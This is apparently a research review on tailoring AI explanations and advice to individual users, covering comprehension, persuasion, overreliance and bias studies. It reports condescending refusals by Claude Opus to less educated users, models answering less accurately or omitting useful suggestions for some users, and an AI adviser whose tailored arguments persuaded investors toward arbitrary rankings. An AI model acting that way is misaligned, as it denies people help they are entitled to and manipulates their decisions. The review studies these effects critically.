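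The effect is surprisingly large. By a standard conversion, the difference between a person's own order and a stranger's is roughly 0.7 standard deviations. Research on expertise reversal implies a difference of about 0.5 between matched and mismatched teaching, if beginners and more knowledgeable learners are equally common. Here the larger effect came from rearranging about 75 words that people could reread as often as they wanted. The profiles were also based on only four short texts and an imperfect measure of similarity, and errors in a profile should make the effect smaller.

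No one has yet repeated the experiment, and it has several limits. The participants were volunteers from lecture halls, social media and a group of doctoral students. With only two questions per recommendation, one lucky guess could move a score from 50% to 100%. Because the sentences disappeared before the questions, people may have remembered their own order better without understanding it better. Keeping the text on the screen during the questions would help separate memory from understanding.

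The choices were also everyday ones, and the sentences described an event without explaining how a system had picked it. A nurse reading about a risk estimate has to understand what a model did, and she may already have a professional habit of checking certain readings first. The same method could be used to work out from her patient notes what order to present information in, but it is not known whether this would help her.

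### Explanations matched to expertise

Education research supports tailoring to prior knowledge, but very few experiments seem to have matched an AI explanation to a reader's expertise and then tested understanding objectively. In 2024, Bahel and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had designed and tested explanations of AI behaviour tailored to individual traits. One was Hostetter's, and the other concerned music recommendations. Preprints from 2025 and 2026 come closer to testing whether matching helps, but none of those discussed here gave beginners and experts the explanations meant for the other group and tested what both groups understood.

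Some recent systems write a different text for each audience, but their evaluations use readers' ratings. In *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), clinicians, data scientists and patients each read explanations written for their own group. On a five-point scale, clinicians rated theirs 4.7 for understandability, while patients rated theirs 4.2 for understandability but only 3.0 for trust. Since nobody read another group's version, patients might have understood the clinicians' text just as well. Participants in the study by Vázquez and colleagues reported understanding a plan better after an adapted explanation than after the first one, but the adapted explanation was also the second they had read about that plan.

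Explanations written by a language model may also not suit the level they were written for. *ELI-Why* (2025) tested GPT-4's answers to 400 "why" questions, written for three levels of education. People acting as teachers identified the intended level only about half the time. If two versions are hard to tell apart, a study comparing matched and mismatched explanations is unlikely to find a difference, even if readers with different levels of knowledge do need different explanations.

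Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ReLay*, used an objective test of comprehension. Fifty Americans without medical training read summaries of health research. This is a related task, but no model was making a recommendation. Experts wrote the first three summaries. For the other three, participants asked a chatbot at least three questions about a study, and GPT-5.2 then wrote a summary based on their questions. Average comprehension scores were 9.03 with the experts' summaries and 9.83 with the tailored ones. Twenty-seven people did better with the tailored summaries and 13 did worse.

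Other parts of the study design may explain the improvement. Asking questions gave people extra time with the material and some answers before they read the summary. The tailored summaries also differed in length and style, and they always came last. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They could have separated the effects by letting everyone question the chatbot and then giving half the participants a summary that ignored the conversation.

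They also looked for readers who gained more than others, but education, health literacy, familiarity with the topic, age and sex did not reliably predict improvement. With 50 people, they could easily have missed a real difference. Ratings of the summaries also had almost no correlation with comprehension.

In a separate automated test, GPT-5.2's summaries met 33% of a reader's requests for help without her profile and 55% with it. But the share of added background claims that a checker could confirm in medical abstracts fell from 64% to 51% when the profile was included. Some of the unconfirmed claims may be true, since the checker compared each claim with only five short extracts.

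Conversation lets a reader reveal what she doesn't know without first taking a test. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024), laypeople understood a model's decisions better after asking questions about them than after reading a fixed explanation. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) tested a language model told to adapt to its listener, and reported better scores on a set of 14 statements. People tended to score higher when the model got them to explain the topic themselves. Explaining a topic is a well-known way to learn it and could help everyone, so the benefit may have come from active practice rather than tailoring.

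Other recent studies gave everyone the same explanations. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) tested 18 computer science students on explanations of how language models work. Novices got 95% of the questions right and experts got them all right. Explanations tailored to novices could therefore have raised their score by at most five percentage points on these questions, though harder questions might have revealed a bigger gap between novices and experts.

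In an exploratory subgroup analysis, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that short expert explanations helped learners who started out stronger, while longer ones from a language model were no better than learning alone. This result would support tailoring only if weaker learners did better with something other than the short expert explanations.

An explanation can also be tailored to what a person is about to do. In *Let people fail!* (Matarese, Rea and colleagues, 2024), people learned to run a simulated nuclear power plant with advice from a computer or a robot. One version of the advice gave the most important reason for the suggested action, while the other gave a reason that applied to the suggestion but not to the action the user had just selected. For instance, if a user was about to raise the power when the system suggested adding water, it might point out that the water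 level was dangerously low.

The researchers expected this second version to teach people the rules better, but detected no improvement on the final test. Only about 11 people used each version with the computer and 11 with the robot, so the experiment could have missed even a large benefit. Another 11 people had no adviser. They tried more actions, damaged the plant more often, and scored higher on the test than three of the four groups that had help.

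## Does tailoring improve decisions, or only satisfaction and persuasion?

People often prefer tailored explanations, and in one recent experiment tailored arguments changed many more minds than untailored ones. Evidence that tailoring leads to better decisions is harder to find. The most promising results come from systems that adapt to how much a person relies on or trusts the AI, and some of these systems change the timing of the advice, not its wording.

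### Judging films and cameras from an explanation

*The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2008) described the first of four experiments on whether tailored explanations help people predict what they will like. Tintarev and Masthoff's 2012 paper reported the other three, one on cameras and two on films. Across the four experiments, they analysed results from 174 students and university staff.

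Participants first said how much they cared about features such as a film's actors or director, and named their favourites. They then rated a film from 1 to 7 after reading its explanation, and again after finding out more about it. The researchers averaged the absolute gaps between the two ratings, because otherwise an overestimate of 3 and an underestimate of 3 would cancel out and look like perfect accuracy.

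The software picked the films at random, so people also had to judge some that they were unlikely to enjoy. Each person got one of three kinds of explanation:

- The popularity version said only whether the film was on a list of top films. For cameras, it was a bar chart of customers' ratings.
- The generic version described features without considering the reader's tastes. A film's text might give its genre and average rating, and a camera's text always gave the type, brand and price.
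- The tailored version described the features that the reader had rated most important. It might say that a film starred one of her favourite actors.

In the first three experiments, participants read Amazon reviews instead of trying the film or camera. In the fourth, they watched short films. The table shows the average gap (lower is better) and how highly people rated the explanation itself, out of 7.

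| Experiment | Gap: popularity | Gap: generic | Gap: tailored | Rating: popularity | Rating: generic | Rating: tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first study | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.38 | 2.50 | 3.09 |
| Films, second study | – | 0.96 | 1.33 | – | 2.72 | 3.31 |
| Cameras | 1.77 | 1.14 | 1.88 | 2.83 | 2.38 | 3.27 |
| Short films, watched | 1.09 | 1.78 | 1.69 | 2.55 | 3.51 | 3.21 |

The second study has no popularity figures because most people in that group dropped out or clicked through without reading.

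In the first three experiments, people liked the tailored explanations more than the generic ones but predicted their own opinions less accurately with them. The camera result is the strongest because both differences were statistically significant. Surprisingly, people made better predictions with the generic camera text even though it usually left out something they would have called important. That text always gave type, brand and price, and only 8% of the choices in the tailored group matched those three features.

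Tailoring reduced effectiveness in one of Tintarev and Masthoff's experiments and didn't detectably improve it in any. Tailored explanations did significantly worse than generic ones only for cameras. When people watched the films, the tailored version did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Tintarev and Masthoff's conclusion that tailoring was "in most cases clearly detrimental" to effectiveness is therefore a little strong.

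### Why the tailored explanations did badly

The researchers suggest that one reason is that tailored explanations raise or lower expectations too far. Someone who reads that a film stars her favourite actor may expect to love it, then find that the actor has a minor role. This idea fits the camera experiment, where first ratings were more spread out with tailored explanations than with generic ones. It doesn't fit the first film study, where first ratings were less spread out with tailored explanations but the gap was still larger.

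People may also be wrong about what they need to know. Most people in the tailored group of the first study chose actors as the most important feature, but a favourite actor is a poor guide to whether a film is good because an actor's performances vary from film to film. Tintarev and Masthoff suggest learning preferences from people's behaviour instead of asking for them.

The measure favours uninformative explanations. A person who gives every film a 4 can be wrong by at most 3 points, while a rating of 6 can be wrong by 5. This probably explains why the popularity version had the smallest gap in the last experiment. Its readers are unlikely to have learned much from being told whether a cartoon was among the top 50 short films. They couldn't rate 29% of the films, and their ratings for the rest were mostly near the middle of the scale.

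Missing ratings could also have distorted the camera result, since readers of the generic text declined to rate 16.7% of cameras and readers of the tailored text only 1.6%. If the generic readers skipped the cameras that were hardest to judge, their average gap would look too small. But if every missing rating counted as a 3-point gap, the generic text would still have the smaller average, about 1.5 compared with 1.9. This advantage disappears only if every missing rating counts as a 6-point gap, the largest possible.

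The correlation between first and second ratings avoids some of these problems, because it measures how well people could tell which films they would like. In the first study it was 0.43 with the popularity version, 0.65 with the generic one and 0.58 with the tailored one. By this measure, describing a film's features probably helped, but choosing the features to suit the reader added nothing.

With every version, people on average underestimated how much they would like things. In earlier research by Tintarev and Masthoff, people minded underestimates less than overestimates, especially for expensive products, where an overestimate can mean buying something disappointing. The errors in these experiments were therefore mostly the kind people mind less, although the Amazon reviews, which tend to be positive, may have raised the second ratings.

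Tailoring didn't always increase satisfaction either. Participants in the first study complained when an explanation omitted a favourite director, which helps explain why they preferred tailored ones. In the last experiment, participants no longer rated tailored explanations above the others. These explanations often named unfamiliar actors, and for cartoons they named the voice actor rather than the character, so a fan of Bugs Bunny might not recognise the name. In every experiment, even the best-liked explanations averaged below the midpoint of the rating scale.

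### Tag clouds and music

A tag cloud shows the words that people have attached to an item, with the most common in the largest type. In *Understanding recommendations by reading the clouds*, Gedikli, Ge and Jannach used tag clouds to explain film recommendations to 19 people. The tailored version showed features the reader would probably like in blue, those she would probably dislike in red, and the rest in black. The software predicted these reactions based on people with similar tastes. The researchers also tested a second tailored explanation, a table that scored each keyword by how strongly it was linked to the reader's past ratings.

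Participants rated each film from 0.5 to 5 twice, first based on its explanation, without seeing the title, and then after reading about the film.

| | Tailored keyword table | Plain cloud | Tailored cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to give a rating | 30.7 seconds | 13.5 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Rating of the explanation | 1.87 | 3.74 | 3.87 |
| Average gap, counting direction | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
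| Correlation between the two ratings | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

People were faster and happier with either cloud, even the untailored one, than with the tailored table, which suggests that the format mattered more than the tailoring. Only the comparison between the two clouds isolates tailoring, and it showed no significant difference in time or liking.

Combining each cloud's average gap with its standard deviation gives a typical error of 1.02 points for the plain cloud and 1.03 for the tailored one. The tailored cloud's average gap is smaller, but overestimates and underestimates cancel out in these averages. The colours apparently did not improve accuracy. They also took a lot of work to produce, because each participant had rated an average of 279 tags several weeks earlier. Gedikli and colleagues hoped that a larger study would show a significant advantage for the tailored cloud, and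 their study of 19 people could have missed a small one.

In *Knowing me, knowing you*, Millecamp, Conati and Verbert (2022) tailored explanations of music recommendations to three traits: need for cognition, musical sophistication and openness. For each trait, they designed one explanation for people with low scores and another for people with high scores. Participants compared the two, so each person also saw the version designed for the other group.

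The researchers recommend showing explanations for all the recommended songs at once. They would make the explanations optional for people with a low need for cognition, keep them brief and understandable without musical knowledge for people with low musical sophistication, and include fewer elements for people low in openness. These suggestions aim to match people's preferences, but the film and camera studies show why that may not improve their choices. A music service would also need to know its users' traits, which the same three researchers had struggled to predict from eye movements.

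### Changing minds about shares

Tailoring can also make advice more persuasive. Tintarev and Masthoff describe a 2001 experiment by Carenini and Moore in which people were more likely to choose a house when the argument for it mentioned things they cared about, such as location. The experiment could not measure whether they would have been happy living there.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, separated two kinds of tailoring that often occur together, how an adviser talks and how it frames its arguments. They asked 240 Americans who had invested in shares to rank three real drug companies, with their names hidden, as long-term investments. Participants then discussed the companies with an AI adviser based on GPT-5.4, which argued for its own ranking, and ranked them again.

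Half of the participants talked to an adviser that matched its style to their personality, for example by using emojis and exclamation marks with an outgoing person. Half, chosen independently of the first group, got arguments fitted to their circumstances and values. In this version, every reply had to connect at least one fact about the person's life, such as their job, age or income, to a point about the shares. An adviser might tell a 60-year-old teacher that a steadier company suits someone close to retirement. The evidence about the companies and the order of the arguments were the same for everyone.

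| | Arguments not fitted | Arguments fitted | Style not matched | Style matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Felt influenced (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 | 4.79 | 4.86 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 | 5.46 | 5.35 |
| Trusted the AI's performance (0–7) | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.32 | 5.33 |

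To measure movement, the researchers added up how many places each company in a participant's ranking was from its place in the AI's ranking, before and after the conversation. Two opposite rankings are 4 apart, and a participant who swaps her top two companies to agree with the AI has moved 2.

Fitting the arguments to the person clearly changed decisions. Matching the style may have led more people to change something, but this effect was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. It also did not move people closer to the AI's ranking.

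Neither kind of tailoring detectably changed any of seven ratings of the AI, including its intelligence, its trustworthiness and the quality of its replies. A company that tested the fitted arguments only with a satisfaction survey would have missed their effect. Participants reported feeling more influenced and noticed the tailoring, but noticing it evidently didn't stop them from changing their rankings.

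### Why influence is not better judgment

This experiment can't show that people who reconsidered after hearing how an investment related to their own lives made better choices. The researchers chose companies that a sensible investor could rank in any order, and they rotated the AI's ranking so that it argued for each of the six possible rankings equally often. The AI could have used the same teacher's age to argue for whichever company the rotation put first.

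Even if one ranking were the best, the AI would have argued for a different one five times out of six. Adopting the AI's ranking therefore meant adopting one at random. The starting distances confirm this. Participants' first rankings were 2.65 from the AI's, close to the average distance of 2.67 between two random rankings. Yet participants were, on average, more confident in their rankings after the conversation than before it.

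To test whether tailored arguments improve judgment, researchers would need questions with right answers and an adviser that is sometimes wrong. In a hypothetical test, a person initially disagrees with an AI on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on half of them.

| | Follows right advice (50 cases) | Follows wrong advice (50 cases) | Times she follows the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
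| Generic arguments | 25 | 15 | 40 | 60 |
| Fitted arguments | 35 | 25 | 60 | 60 |

The tailored arguments make the user follow the AI 50% more often, but they don't improve her decisions. If the AI were right more often, her results would improve, but only because she was following it more.

The control version was also rather dry, so some of the effect may come from having concrete examples at all. An adviser who gave lively examples about a typical investor might have changed more minds without knowing anything about the person. A mismatched control would be awkward here because people would notice if the adviser got their job wrong.

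Rahman and colleagues also compared beginner and intermediate investors with advanced ones. The less experienced group felt more influenced (5.14 against 4.29 out of 7) and gained more confidence. More of them also changed their rankings (52.0% against 38.6%), but this difference was not significant after correction. The effect of tailoring the arguments did not differ reliably between the two groups. Less experienced people may simply be easier to persuade. In the skin experiments, language-model explanations of wrong diagnoses similarly misled laypeople.

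### Tailoring when some advice is wrong

None of the results on films, cameras, music or shares is direct evidence about appropriate reliance, because researchers can measure it only by giving people both right and wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adds that only cases where the person initially disagrees with the AI are informative.

The driving experiments by Silva and colleagues included wrong advice. The first study, with 30 people, compared explanations written as sentences with feature maps and decision trees. People ranked sentences highest and accepted less wrong advice with them than with maps. Trees took longest to read, but people using them were less likely to make several mistakes in a row. People's preferences didn't predict which format they would perform best with.

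In the second study, 60 people each tried two ways of choosing the format. One was always the balanced method, which considers both the driver's likes and her past mistakes. The other was one of four alternatives:

| Compared with | Result for the balanced method |
|---|---|
| Random choice | Drivers accepted less wrong advice and felt it suited them better |
| Likes only | Drivers accepted less wrong advice and took shorter routes, but gave the explanations fewer likes |
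| Past mistakes only | No significant difference |
| Sentences for everyone | No significant difference |

The second row shows the risk of tailoring to preferences alone. When the software gave drivers the kind of explanation they liked, they clicked "yes" more often and made worse decisions. Drivers' opinions also depended on when the researchers asked. Looking back, they tended to say the balanced method had suited them better than the one based on their likes. They were also very positive about the method that ignored their likes and considered only their mistakes. Silva and colleagues think people may not care much about their preferred format until they are doing well at the task.

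The last row compares tailoring with the best generic explanation and shows no detectable gain from tailoring. Tailoring's advantage over random choice is less informative, because random choice shows users the misleading maps a third of the time. A designer could avoid that problem without tailoring by dropping the maps for everyone.

Silva and colleagues see a different benefit. When nobody knows which format is best in a new setting, the balanced method might find a good one without a separate study. But their data are too limited to support their claim that it will not do worse than the best format. If the 60 people were divided evenly, only about 15 compared it with sentences, and a study that small would usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations.

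The task also made it unusually easy for explanations to help, because wrong suggestions came with clues that drivers had learned to look for. A real system's explanation of a wrong answer may look just like its explanation of a right one.

### Adapting to measured overreliance

A more direct approach is to find out who follows wrong advice and change the help those people get. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reported that a person's rate of overreliance stayed stable throughout a session but correlated only marginally with personality. This suggests measuring overreliance while people work instead of using a personality questionnaire.

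In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) did this with probe questions, for which they deliberately made the AI's recommendation wrong. Participants played doctors treating as many sick aliens as they could in 20 minutes. Treating each alien meant solving a logic puzzle. The AI gave its recommendation and explanation before the participant's first choice, after it, or not at all.

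The researchers expected easy puzzles to make the best probes. Someone who follows wrong advice on an easy puzzle probably hasn't checked it, whereas almost anyone might follow it on a hard one. After two well-chosen probes, they could predict with more than 90% accuracy whether a person would be in the half that relied more on wrong advice, compared with 50% for guessing. This is much better than most attempts to infer personality from behaviour, perhaps because the probes measure reliance on wrong advice directly.

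In a second experiment, the software used two probes to sort people into groups and gave each group a different pattern of help. For example, people who tend to overrely should not see a recommendation when the AI is uncertain. More careful people can see it even when it is wrong, because they are likely to check it and may reach the right answer faster. The tailored help made overreliers more accurate than the comparison versions did, but all the versions worked about equally well for everyone else.

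This study is better evidence for tailoring than most of those above, because it measured whether people decided correctly when some of the advice was wrong. But it doesn't show a crossover, in which each group does best with a different kind of help. If careful people do equally well with any kind, a designer interested only in accuracy could give everyone the version made for overreliers and skip the probes. Sorting people would then be worthwhile only if it saved the careful ones time, which was one of the researchers' aims.

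Probes would also be hard to use at work. A hospital could not show a nurse a false alarm about a real patient. It might use old cases with known outcomes during training, but she might behave differently there than with real patients, and Swaroop and colleagues suspect that overreliance depends on the task and even on the day.

### Adapting to trust as it changes

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, adapted to users' trust in the AI, which changes during a session. Laypeople answered 30 science questions in a row, and doctors diagnosed 30 written cases. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's, and gave a final answer. They then learned whether they and the AI had been right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers simulated the AI, setting it to be right about 71% of the time in most of the experiments and 64% in a version that overstated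 its confidence.

Doctors' trust in the AI after one case predicted whether they followed its advice on the next. When they first disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. In such cases, they also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times.

The researchers therefore changed the explanation to counter the person's current level of trust. The AI gave reasons for its answer when trust was low, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance (accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice) by up to 38% and improved the accuracy of decisions by up to 20%. Making people pause when their trust was high also reduced overreliance, but pauses did not help people who trusted the AI too little.

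This experiment bears more directly on appropriate reliance than the others here because it counted both kinds of error. The adaptation depends only on trust, so a person with high trust reads arguments against right answers as well as wrong ones. Seeing such an argument therefore doesn't indicate that the advice is wrong. The improvement in accuracy suggests that people used the arguments to reconsider rather than simply switching sides.

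It is less clear how much of the benefit requires tailoring. A generic alternative, which would not require measuring trust, is to give everyone the reasons for and against every recommendation. People would have more to read, and the extra reasons might cancel each other out, so tailoring could still be better. A fair test would compare the two approaches directly.

A working system would also need an estimate of how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of estimating trust from people's behaviour alone, and none was accurate enough to identify moments of high and low trust. Asking for a rating after every case is practical in an experiment, but a nurse who gets dozens of alerts in a shift would soon stop answering carefully.

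### Letting software learn which help works

Other researchers have software learn by trial and error which kind of help works best. In two experiments by Buçinca and Gajos, people were more accurate when such software chose their help than when they always got the AI's answer, according to the AlphaGalileo press release *AI Recommendations*. In many cases, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Always giving the AI's answer may be a weak comparison, though, because it invites people to accept the answer without thinking.

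In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a tool called Modiste that learns which form of support suits each person, such as a language model's prediction or the consensus of experts. They used simulations to find which patterns of expertise make tailored support better than one policy for everybody. Someone who is strong on some questions and weak on others could benefit from getting help only with the weak ones, while someone who needs the same help throughout would gain nothing from tailoring.

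Srinivasan and Thomason object that this approach assumes people will keep responding to the same support in the same way. In their view, each good or bad experience changes a person's trust, and so how she uses the next piece of advice. Swaroop and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem. People who had always seen the AI's answer first seemed to learn to use it differently from people who had seen a mixture. Software that learns what works for someone in her first week may therefore need to keep testing the alternatives, since its choices will have changed how she responds to them.

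## Should the system choose the explanation, or should the reader?

A simpler alternative to automatic tailoring is to give everyone the same well-made explanation, and another is to let readers choose how much detail to see. With either design, the system doesn't need personal data to work out who the reader is, and it can't misjudge them.

### One good explanation for everyone

*Visual or Textual* (Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026) compared two explanation formats in CourseMapper, a learning platform. Students mark the concepts they didn't understand, and the platform recommends videos and articles about them. In the visual version, each concept has its own colour. A coloured band beside each video shows which concepts it matches, and clicking a highlighted phrase opens a bar chart. The text version gives the same similarity scores in sentences. Fifty-four people tried both versions and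 rated the system after each.

| Rating | Text | Visual |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 5.28 | 5.64 |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 4.01 | 4.21 |
| Control (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.98 |
| Transparency (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.94 |

Only the differences in trust and satisfaction were statistically significant. The researchers then tested whether ten characteristics changed these results, including the Big Five personality traits, need for cognition, familiarity with charts and technical expertise. Four of the 40 possible interactions were significant. For example, the visual version increased trust among people with average or high conscientiousness but made no detectable difference for those low in it. No group clearly did better with text in any of the four cases, so there was no crossover interaction. Ain and colleagues conclude that tailoring the format to personality may be unnecessary.

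Six of the 54 people still preferred text. A button for switching formats, which CourseMapper has, would serve them without a personality test.

The visual version's advantage may have come partly from its layout, because it showed the similarity scores immediately, while readers of the text had to press a button to see them. The results are also all self-ratings. The researchers describe the extra trust as appropriate, but they didn't test whether people could recognise a poor recommendation. They also cite an earlier study in which lay users preferred visual explanations but performed better with text.

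A single explanation can also combine the two formats. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven visualizations, including SHAP charts, a LIME chart and heat maps, with and without a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Each visualization had a single text for non-technical users, engineers and decision-makers. The text explained what the model was for, how to read the picture, and what it showed in this case.

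On five-point scales, the text raised average perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Ratings rose for all seven visualizations, and perceived understanding rose most for two that people had found hardest to understand. People who rarely used explanation tools gained most, but the researchers report a benefit at every level of experience. If so, a company could show the text to everyone. People spent about 5% longer on pages with the text, but this difference could be due to chance.

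Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works", but the experiment did not test their understanding objectively. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text might create an illusion of understanding. Some of the extra trust may also have come from information about performance. The text for a heat map of a faulty circuit board includes the finding that such maps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which gives even someone who can't read the map a reason to trust the model. In the skin experiments, fluent text made laypeople more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

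These studies show that one version can suit people with different traits and experience. Neither included an automatically tailored explanation, which might do better.

### Letting readers pick the level of detail

Some of the researchers behind CourseMapper had earlier tried giving readers a choice. In *Is More Always Better?*, Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues (2022) describe a system that recommends tweets to academics based on their publications. It offers three levels of explanation:

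- The basic level highlights the reader's interest in the tweet and gives a similarity score.
- The intermediate level, which opens with a click on "Why this tweet?", is a grid showing how similar each of her interests is to each keyword in the tweet.
- The advanced level, one more click away, shows the steps of the calculation with example numbers.

Thirty-one published researchers rated every level of explanation. Of the 26 who commented on having several levels, 23 found the choice helpful. One participant expected to want more detail "when something goes wrong", which a fixed profile of the reader could not predict. Five participants wanted a single explanation, and one of them wanted the system to choose it.

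Choice also protects readers from a designer's wrong assumptions. People with a high need for cognition were less satisfied with the advanced level than other people were, and they made 12 of the 15 critical comments about it. Some couldn't read the small lettering, and others were disappointed that the numbers were examples and not their own data. A designer might reasonably have assigned this group the advanced level, but with a choice, those who disliked it could go back a level.

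This result is tentative. Chatti and colleagues tested six characteristics against seven ratings, and six of the 42 interactions were significant. About two would be significant by chance, and none of the six would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers also told all participants to look at all three levels, so the study can't show which levels people would open on their own or whether they would stop at the right one.

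More levels of explanation are not always useful. The team left the explanation of the algorithm out of CourseMapper because most users of the earlier system had found it too technical or unnecessary. Even without it, 36 of CourseMapper's 54 participants called the more detailed of the remaining levels unnecessary.

The main weakness of letting readers choose is that those who would gain most from more explanation may not ask for it. In the tutoring experiments, students who seemed likely to benefit rarely looked at explanations until the program opened them automatically. Readers also have to notice that something is missing. A nurse who assumes that the first reading in an alert had the most influence on the model's output has no reason to open the full list of scores.

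A button for more detail does little to help someone who already finds the explanation hard. Some of the less technical participants in the tweet study struggled with even the basic and intermediate levels, and one called the explanation "a little overwhelming at first". They needed a simpler level, which the system did not have.

Designers can reduce these problems by putting everything a reader needs to decide safely on the first screen. In the hospital example, that would include the warning that the lactate result is nine hours old. The software could also show more detail automatically when a case is unusual, such as when two readings conflict. This adapts the explanation to the patient's case without needing information about the nurse.

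### How systems misjudge readers

Automatic tailoring can reach people who would never ask for help, but the system has to classify them correctly. In the earlier example of novices and experts, misclassifying a third of readers cancelled the gain from tailoring.

Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, gave seven language models more than seven years of a company's Slack messages and had them estimate how much individual employees knew about various subjects. 27 employees then rated their own knowledge. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, differed from these self-ratings by 21% on average. More messages from a person barely improved the estimates. Some of the disagreement may come from employees misjudging themselves, and newer models may do better.

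A language model can also estimate a reader's ability without being asked. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied three small models from 2024. To measure the expertise a model attributes to a user, they compared its internal activity when a user claimed expertise ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") with its activity when a user claimed to be a beginner. When they artificially increased the activity associated with expertise, the models' answers became harder to read, so the measure seems to capture something that affects how a model writes.

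The researchers then added a short description of the user to questions about 20 occupations. Mentioning gender, race or income could change the models' internal estimate of the user's expertise, although none of these shows what someone knows about a job. The changes didn't always follow familiar stereotypes, and one model gave relatively high estimates for low-income, Black and Hispanic users. Of the three characteristics, only income clearly changed the reading level of the answers. A company that checked only the answers might therefore miss a bias that could surface in another task.

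Education also affected the models' answers. Fuentes and Mueller treat it as relevant information because a graduate is more likely to be an expert. But "I never attended college" is weak evidence about whether an experienced electrician understands a wiring problem.

Models seem to rely more on stereotypes when they know less about the person. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much models' judgments of students from various backgrounds differed from their judgments of a comparison student. The average difference was 0.19 on the study's scale when the prompt described the students vaguely, and 0.07 when it gave concrete measures. For socioeconomic background, the difference fell from 0.31 to 0.08.

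These results suggest choosing an explanation based on what a student has got right or wrong, rather than on her background. The test prompt in *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) instead gives a model details such as a student's caste or race, college, income and gender, and asks for the explanation that best suits her experience and prior knowledge. It includes no test score, so the model can only infer what she knows from the groups she belongs to.

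Adding information about a user doesn't always make a model's answers more individual. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that most models given a demographic profile answered for a typical member of the group. In a preliminary experiment with GPT-5.1, the researchers added values drawn from survey data to the profile, and a measure of how alike the answers were rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They recommend using a person's history with the system instead of demographic labels.

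It may also be hard to train a model to use demographic information only when it helps. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested models that respond to speech and can infer a speaker's gender or age from the voice. The models that stereotyped less by gender also tended to personalize less when asked to. Stating the speaker's demographics explicitly increased both personalization and stereotyping.

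### Who gets less information

A reader may need a simpler explanation, but she is worse off if it is also less accurate or leaves out something useful. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies of imaginary users before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all answered questions about common misconceptions less accurately when the biography described someone who was less educated or not a native English speaker.

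Claude Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from users with both characteristics, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking 44% of the time. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies were often caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. The models they tested are also more than two years old.

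A recent study of requests in weaker English found a smaller problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated real requests written in Chinese into several English versions of varying quality. They tested 34 open-weight models (models anyone can download) on writing tasks such as drafting a message. The models seldom copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but they tended to give less organised answers to poorly organised requests.

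The researchers rated several aspects of each request's English from 1 to 4. For each one-point improvement in an aspect, answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point quality scale. A request rated 4 on one aspect would therefore get an answer about 0.12 to 0.42 points better than a request rated 1. For comparison, a model ten times larger gave answers about 0.21 points better.

Some of the worse answers may be due to less informative requests rather than bias against the writer, because the rating partly measured how fully a request developed its ideas. Either way, a tailoring system that lets people ask questions in their own words may serve fluent writers better, even if it stores nothing about its users.

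Storing a profile can also narrow what people are told. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for advice on behalf of 50 imaginary people. For each question, they collected about 20 possible suggestions and identified the ones that would be useful to each person. The table shows how many of the useful suggestions four of the models mentioned.

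| Model | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 34.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.8% | 50.4% |

A shorter list can be easier to use, so these drops are not all harmful. But the chance that a model left out a useful suggestion varied with the person's gender, age and physical health. Explanations could have the same problem. A system that tailored explanations of loan refusals might recommend a larger deposit to men and a guarantor to women, when either change would work for both.

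Wang and colleagues also asked the models to consider, before answering, whether the personal information was necessary. This removed many irrelevant references to personal details but restored few of the missing suggestions. When GPT-5.4-mini had a profile and past conversations, the instruction raised its share of useful suggestions from 39.1% to 45.4%, still far below the 86.5% it reached without personal information. Details such as a person's age can therefore limit a model's answer even when the model doesn't mention them.

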